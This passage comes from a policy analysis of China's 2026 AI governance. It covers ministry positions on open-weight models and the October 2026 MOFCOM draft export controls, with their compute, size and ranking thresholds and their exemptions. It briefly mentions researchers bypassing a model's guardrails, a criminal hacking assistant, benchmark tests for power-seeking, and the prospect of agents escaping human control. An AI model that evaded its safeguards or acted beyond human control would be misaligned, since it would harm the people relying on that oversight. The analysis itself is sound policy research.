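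Sheehan's earlier work suggests why such an essay might matter. The party uses its media to show officials and companies what it cares about, sometimes before regulators act and sometimes to explain actions already taken. Articles about recommendation algorithms, for example, helped prepare the way for rules on those algorithms. But a warning about human survival is much less specific than a complaint about a news app, and Qing Yuan does not say which office should do what.

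Qing Yuan's essay is compatible with the foreign ministry's dismissal of a slowdown two months earlier, though the two might seem to show a diplomat and a party theorist working for different constituencies. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay calls for red lines, early warning and emergency response, along with room for industry to experiment. It also repeats the standard complaint that some countries use national security as an excuse for export controls.

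The essay doesn't take one side on open source either. Qing Yuan writes that criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and that a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Qing Yuan also recommends developing and sharing open-source tools for detecting deepfakes, tracing vulnerabilities and identifying risks, and regrets that distrust between the major powers has held back cooperation on open-source sharing. A safety researcher could support all of this, since publishing a tool that finds dangerous flaws is different from publishing a dangerous model. But Qing Yuan doesn't say whether the essay's red lines would ever prevent a company from releasing weights.

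Opinion outside government is more mixed than the foreign ministry's language suggests. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and his colleague Sophie Zhuang (2026) find that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are skeptical of a slowdown but have not rejected it outright. This difference between officials and experts concerns how fast to build AI, however, and someone who wants to go slower could still prefer open models.

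### Documented disagreement and inference

A 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) complicates Lee's division between authorities that favor control and ministries that favor speed. CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), so one might expect it to defend open models. The report's four authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Ding translated part of the report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

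These authors warn that open-source communities make misuse easier, citing KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking assistant that appeared on GitHub and took under five minutes to install. Ding contrasts this with another analysis, which found the tool helpful to low-level hackers but technically underwhelming. The example is also weak evidence about China's flagship models, since it concerns a ready-made criminal tool and not the release of powerful weights.

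The table compares what Western analysts report about the main bodies. A dash means only that that row's source contains no relevant statement.

| Body | Role | On open source | On severe risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party Central Committee | Approves issues for regulation | — | Called in 2024 for oversight of AI safety | Sheehan |
| CAC, with TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Regulates the internet, data and AI; drafts rules and standards | Flaws can spread from open models, and criminals can adapt them | Humans should keep the final say; emergency controls | Sheehan and Singer |
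| Ministry of Science and Technology | Oversees research and development | — | Its expert committee called in 2021 for lasting human control | Sheehan |
| MIIT, through CAICT | Oversees industry; CAICT studies policy and tests models | Open-source communities make misuse easier | Lists failures of "value alignment" among unknown risks | ChinAI |
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad and advises the government | — | Focuses on catastrophic risk | Singer and colleagues |

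The two filled cells on open source are very similar. Experts working for the internet regulator and experts working for the industry ministry both worry about criminals, and neither group asks for a ban. The cells show no disagreement between the regulator and the ministry about publishing weights, though there may be one.

The supposed camps also overlap, because a person or company can hold both positions. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, has worked closely with the CAC, and is a member of CnAISDA. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's expert committee and advised the State Council. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign an international set of frontier safety commitments, in May 2024, and less than a year later it had decided to publish its flagship models.

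Priorities can shift within one institute. In April 2024, CAICT's safety benchmark included tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". A year later, Ding found that the benchmark's latest update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Perhaps the institute lost interest in severe risks, or perhaps hallucination was easier to measure and more useful to industry. No one has identified a rival ministry that was involved in the change.

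The sources document competition for influence. Sheehan quotes a description of China's ministries as a "fractious and highly competitive group", and wrote in 2024 that several parts of the state wanted to lead AI governance. The contest over a national safety institute fits this pattern. But two offices can compete for control of a policy they agree on. Nothing in Sheehan's or Singer's work shows one ministry trying to restrict open weights while another resisted. The idea of such a split is an inference from the ministries' usual jobs, and CAICT's report suggests that those jobs are an unreliable guide to their positions.

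The lack of visible conflict doesn't prove that the ministries agree, either. They bargain in private, and by the time the CAC collects signatures for a final regulation, they have settled any dispute or hidden it in vague wording. Outsiders are more likely to see disagreement while a rule is still a draft. In 2023, they could compare the CAC's first version with the one that took effect and see how much the regulator had given up.

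## What the 2026 export controls show

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed draft export controls on the country's most advanced AI models. The draft is probably the closest Beijing has come to stating in writing when control should take priority over openness.

### From private talks to a public draft

MOFCOM had led talks on limits since June, and the state planning agency was also involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters revealed the talks in early July. MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. The strictest option was to bar public release, CNAS writes in The Wire China's *Can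 China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) adds that the limits might have covered both open and closed models. Officials also considered restricting the funding of AI startups and making the theft or leak of a company's model technology an offense under the 2015 National Security Law.

Washington had just taken a similar step. On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon reported that researchers had bypassed Mythos 5's guardrails. RANE considered Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore had reason to act both because their own companies were openly releasing models that could help attackers and because their main rival had started to guard such models as a national asset.

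The October draft is milder than the strictest option from July. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October.

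MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had already consulted major companies and the relevant industry regulators. Perhaps the companies talked officials out of harsher rules, as they may have done with the generative AI regulation in 2023. But Xi had also praised openness in the meantime, and the harsher rules were an option raised in a private meeting, not a first draft. The Foreign Trade Law gives MOFCOM the job of drawing up this catalogue with other departments, so it isn't a sign of a quarrel that the internet regulator, whose experts had warned about open models in Framework 2.0, did not issue the announcement.

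### Which models would need a license

The catalogue has two lists. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the 2025 version, explains that technologies on the prohibited list may not leave China under any circumstances. Exporting technologies on the restricted list requires permission, through a review process set out in other laws. The draft would add 14 items to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list.

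Token Runner goes through the draft's annex item by item. A large model would be on the restricted list if it met any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The restricted list would also cover advanced agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The annex describes these as able to break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. The list also includes designs for AI chips at 14 nanometers or below and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Yicai's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* also mentions AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

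The prohibited list would include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense or core government work.

None of the three tests for large models measures danger directly. Computing power and size are easy to check before release, but they are only rough guides to what a model can do. The ranking test is relative, so a model could leave the restricted list because ten others had overtaken it, without becoming safer. CNAS had warned in July that officials would make mistakes without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model on the wrong side of "a badly drawn line" would spread worldwide.

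The exemptions are broad. Companies could still sell access to a restricted model through an API, a website or an app, and offer lightweight versions that run on a customer's device. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases, MOFCOM's spokesperson promised automatic licenses and other shortcuts, so that companies could in most cases export as soon as they reported. The same shortcuts would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centers abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards.

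The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register before exporting any technology in the draft, and must also register exports they had already begun by then. They report who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much it will cost. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. Registration isn't a license, as Token Runner points out, so MOFCOM learns about an export without having to approve it. The spokesperson said this would help officials understand export demand and guard against potential risks. Registration is also what one would expect from a government that wants more information before deciding how strict to be.

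### What would happen to a successor to Kimi K3

Under the draft rules, Kimi K3 would pass the size test, at 2.8 trillion parameters, but would be exempt because its weights were already public when the draft appeared. Moonshot published them on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The same applies to Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and was released on 13 August, according to Lv's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026).

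If Moonshot had an unreleased successor of the same size, that model would be restricted because of its size, regardless of its training or ranking. The controls would treat it differently depending on how Moonshot supplied it to foreigners. The middle column below follows the spokesperson's answers, and the last column is an inference from how each supply method works.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect | Could Moonshot still cut off a user? |
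|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls | Yes |
| Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic license available | Yes |
| A foreign customer's own servers | Within the controls, with no shortcut mentioned | Only with difficulty |
| Published weights | Automatic license, usually immediate | No |

The last two rows look backward if the main aim is to prevent misuse. A foreign bank that installs the model on its own servers is a single, known user, yet it would face the heaviest procedure, while publishing the model for everyone would get an automatic license. Moonshot could even publish the weights first, and the bank could then download them without a license because they would be public technology. The rules make more sense if the ministries wanted to monitor private transfers of know-how while protecting open source.

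The ministries have left several points unclear, most importantly whether officials could refuse an automatic license or delay one while they test the model. If they could, the license would let them block publication, and otherwise it would be little more than a notice. The spokesperson's statement that companies could "basically" export once they report leaves room for exceptions but does not describe any.

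The prohibition also leaves unclear where a general-purpose model ends and a prohibited hacking tool begins. Read literally, it could cover many flagship models, as Huang Li's proposed list would. The ministries presumably mean purpose-built systems, but the item's name does not make this clear.

A smaller problem with the ranking test is that a model nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking. But Chinese developers often offer a model online before they publish its weights. Kimi K3 topped a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its launch, eleven days before its weights came out. So officials would often have a ranking, but they would still have to decide whether first place on one specialized leaderboard counts, and how much of an upgraded model is new if it builds on weights that are already public.

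Moonshot soon produced a real case when it unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class open-weight model" (roughly 3 trillion parameters). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November. The release therefore came after the draft but during the public comment period, when the rules could require registration at most.

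Another developer, MiniMax, seems to have assumed that open release counts as an export. According to Token Runner, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The export control announcement does not list open-source release among the cases that need registration, but it does list licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which an open-source license arguably does.

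Officials showed no sign of regretting the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 21 November, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, praised it as the world's largest open-source model. The article also cited industry ministry figures showing that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads, and explained how companies could publish weights and still make money. It did not mention the export controls. The article was publicity and doesn't show how officials will handle the next license application. But if the party had wanted companies to take the draft as a hint to stop publishing, it would hardly have celebrated the largest model on the list five weeks later.

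### How the forecasts compare with the draft

The draft fits well with Sheehan's view that open source is too politically useful for the party to drop. One of the two main reasons the spokesperson gave for the AI controls was to encourage open source and sharing. That is an odd reason to restrict exports, which suggests the ministries also wanted to reassure open-source developers.

The draft also fits the mixture of open and closed models that The Strategist predicted in July. Companies can keep their weights private and sell API access abroad without a license, so staying closed takes slightly less paperwork than releasing weights. Some people in the industry have long wanted both. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in People's Daily in 2025 that open and closed source should be the industry's "two legs". Moonshot technicians told The Strategist in May 2026 that their research team favored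 open source while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. A month earlier, the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese labs would eventually be unable to afford to train expensive models and give them away. If that happens, companies could close their best models without any order from Beijing, and outsiders might wrongly attribute the change to the export controls.

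Two weeks before the draft, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, made a more pessimistic forecast. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that China's most powerful models were "unlikely to remain freely downloadable". The publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later is evidence against an early closure. But the forecast could still prove right, because the draft would create a licensing step at which officials could later stop a release.

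CNAS had expected growing tension between openness and security. After the draft appeared, its analyst Vivek Chilukuri wrote in a CNAS commentary that it marked a "potential shift" away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of models but was not doing so. Thorbecke's reading fits the text better, because the ministries would gain an official way to intervene but have promised to let open-source releases through for now.

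Both forecasts could be right, because Sheehan was talking about open source in general and Fedasiuk about the strongest models. Beijing could withhold a few flagship models while promoting open release of the rest. The difference between the forecasts would show if a company applied to publish a leading model and officials refused.

Webster has given the most detailed account of what might lead Chinese officials to curb open releases. He expects them to do so only when risks they cannot reduce by other means outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks the risk of cyberattacks would not easily meet that test. China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, who have stronger models anyway, so a new open model would matter mainly if it helped another attacker that had the skill, computing power and motive to strike China and lacked only a better model. Webster is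 unsure whether any such group exists. He also raises the risk to China's reputation if the world blamed a Chinese model for a catastrophe, and compares this to the recriminations over COVID-19.

The spokesperson's main example, malicious code used against critical infrastructure, is close to the cyber threat Webster describes. But the ministries did not respond by restricting open models in general, which suggests they thought safeguards or other measures would be enough. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, which is consistent with that reading. Webster had named removing dangerous material from training data as one alternative to a ban. If this works, officials have less reason to refuse a license, though someone with their own hacking data could try to train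 the skills back in.

Webster wrote in August that Beijing had not decided how to strike the balance, and that claim needs a small update. Two ministries have now agreed on numerical criteria for which models to watch. This gives Beijing a clearer way to raise the main question for open weights, which is what would make one of those models too dangerous to publish. The ministries have not explained this, so Beijing remains undecided on it.

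### Misuse, national advantage and loss of control

The draft resembles the tiered governance that Chen Bing proposed in May. Most AI technology would remain free to export, advanced models would need a license, and some technologies could not be exported. The spokesperson described the approach as graded and classified management. But Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier technology, whereas the ministries would give an open frontier model an automatic license. The prohibited AI items that MOFCOM and Global Times describe depend on a system's purpose or training data, so none of them would keep a general-purpose model in China just because it had become too capable.

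A promise to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization further supports the one-strategy reading. The spokesperson said China would make it easier to export the technology they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. This fits Cheung and Wang's account of the organization, since an export control justified partly on safety grounds would also reward countries that join. The benefit might be modest, however, because nonmembers could still download any published model, and uncertainty about future licenses could make foreign users look for alternatives.

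Many details of the draft make more sense as protection for Chinese technology than as protection against dangerous AI. The ministries plan to remove items from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. An old hacking tool may well be less dangerous than a new one, but the list also includes chip designs and large computing clusters, which are valuable mainly because rivals want them. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times said the update was needed both for national security and to keep core technologies from flowing abroad. The spokesperson stressed misuse and human control when explaining the AI items and did not give a technological lead as a reason, but the choice of items suggests that the lead mattered too.

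The official references to loss of control are weaker evidence than they seem. The spokesperson said the revision would guard against technology getting out of control (失控) and spreading improperly. This remark covered all three fields in the draft, including solar cells, so "out of control" most likely means that the state loses control over who has the technology, not that the technology escapes its operators.

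Elsewhere the spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI "always under human control" and that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. The spokesperson also mentioned inherent and derivative risks, which is close to the distinction Arcesati noticed in Xi's speech. So MOFCOM has adopted some of the language of China's safety diplomacy, but its concrete examples were about people misusing AI, such as hostile groups that might use it to attack government systems.

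The limits on agents look most like a rule about AI acting on its own, since a system that runs 60 agents at once is harder to supervise than a chatbot. But an export license is poorly suited to that problem because it controls who may receive a system and does not affect how the system behaves or how its developer tests it. A company that was refused a license could still run the same agents in its own data center in China. If they escaped human control there, the effects would spread abroad over the internet without anyone exporting the technology.
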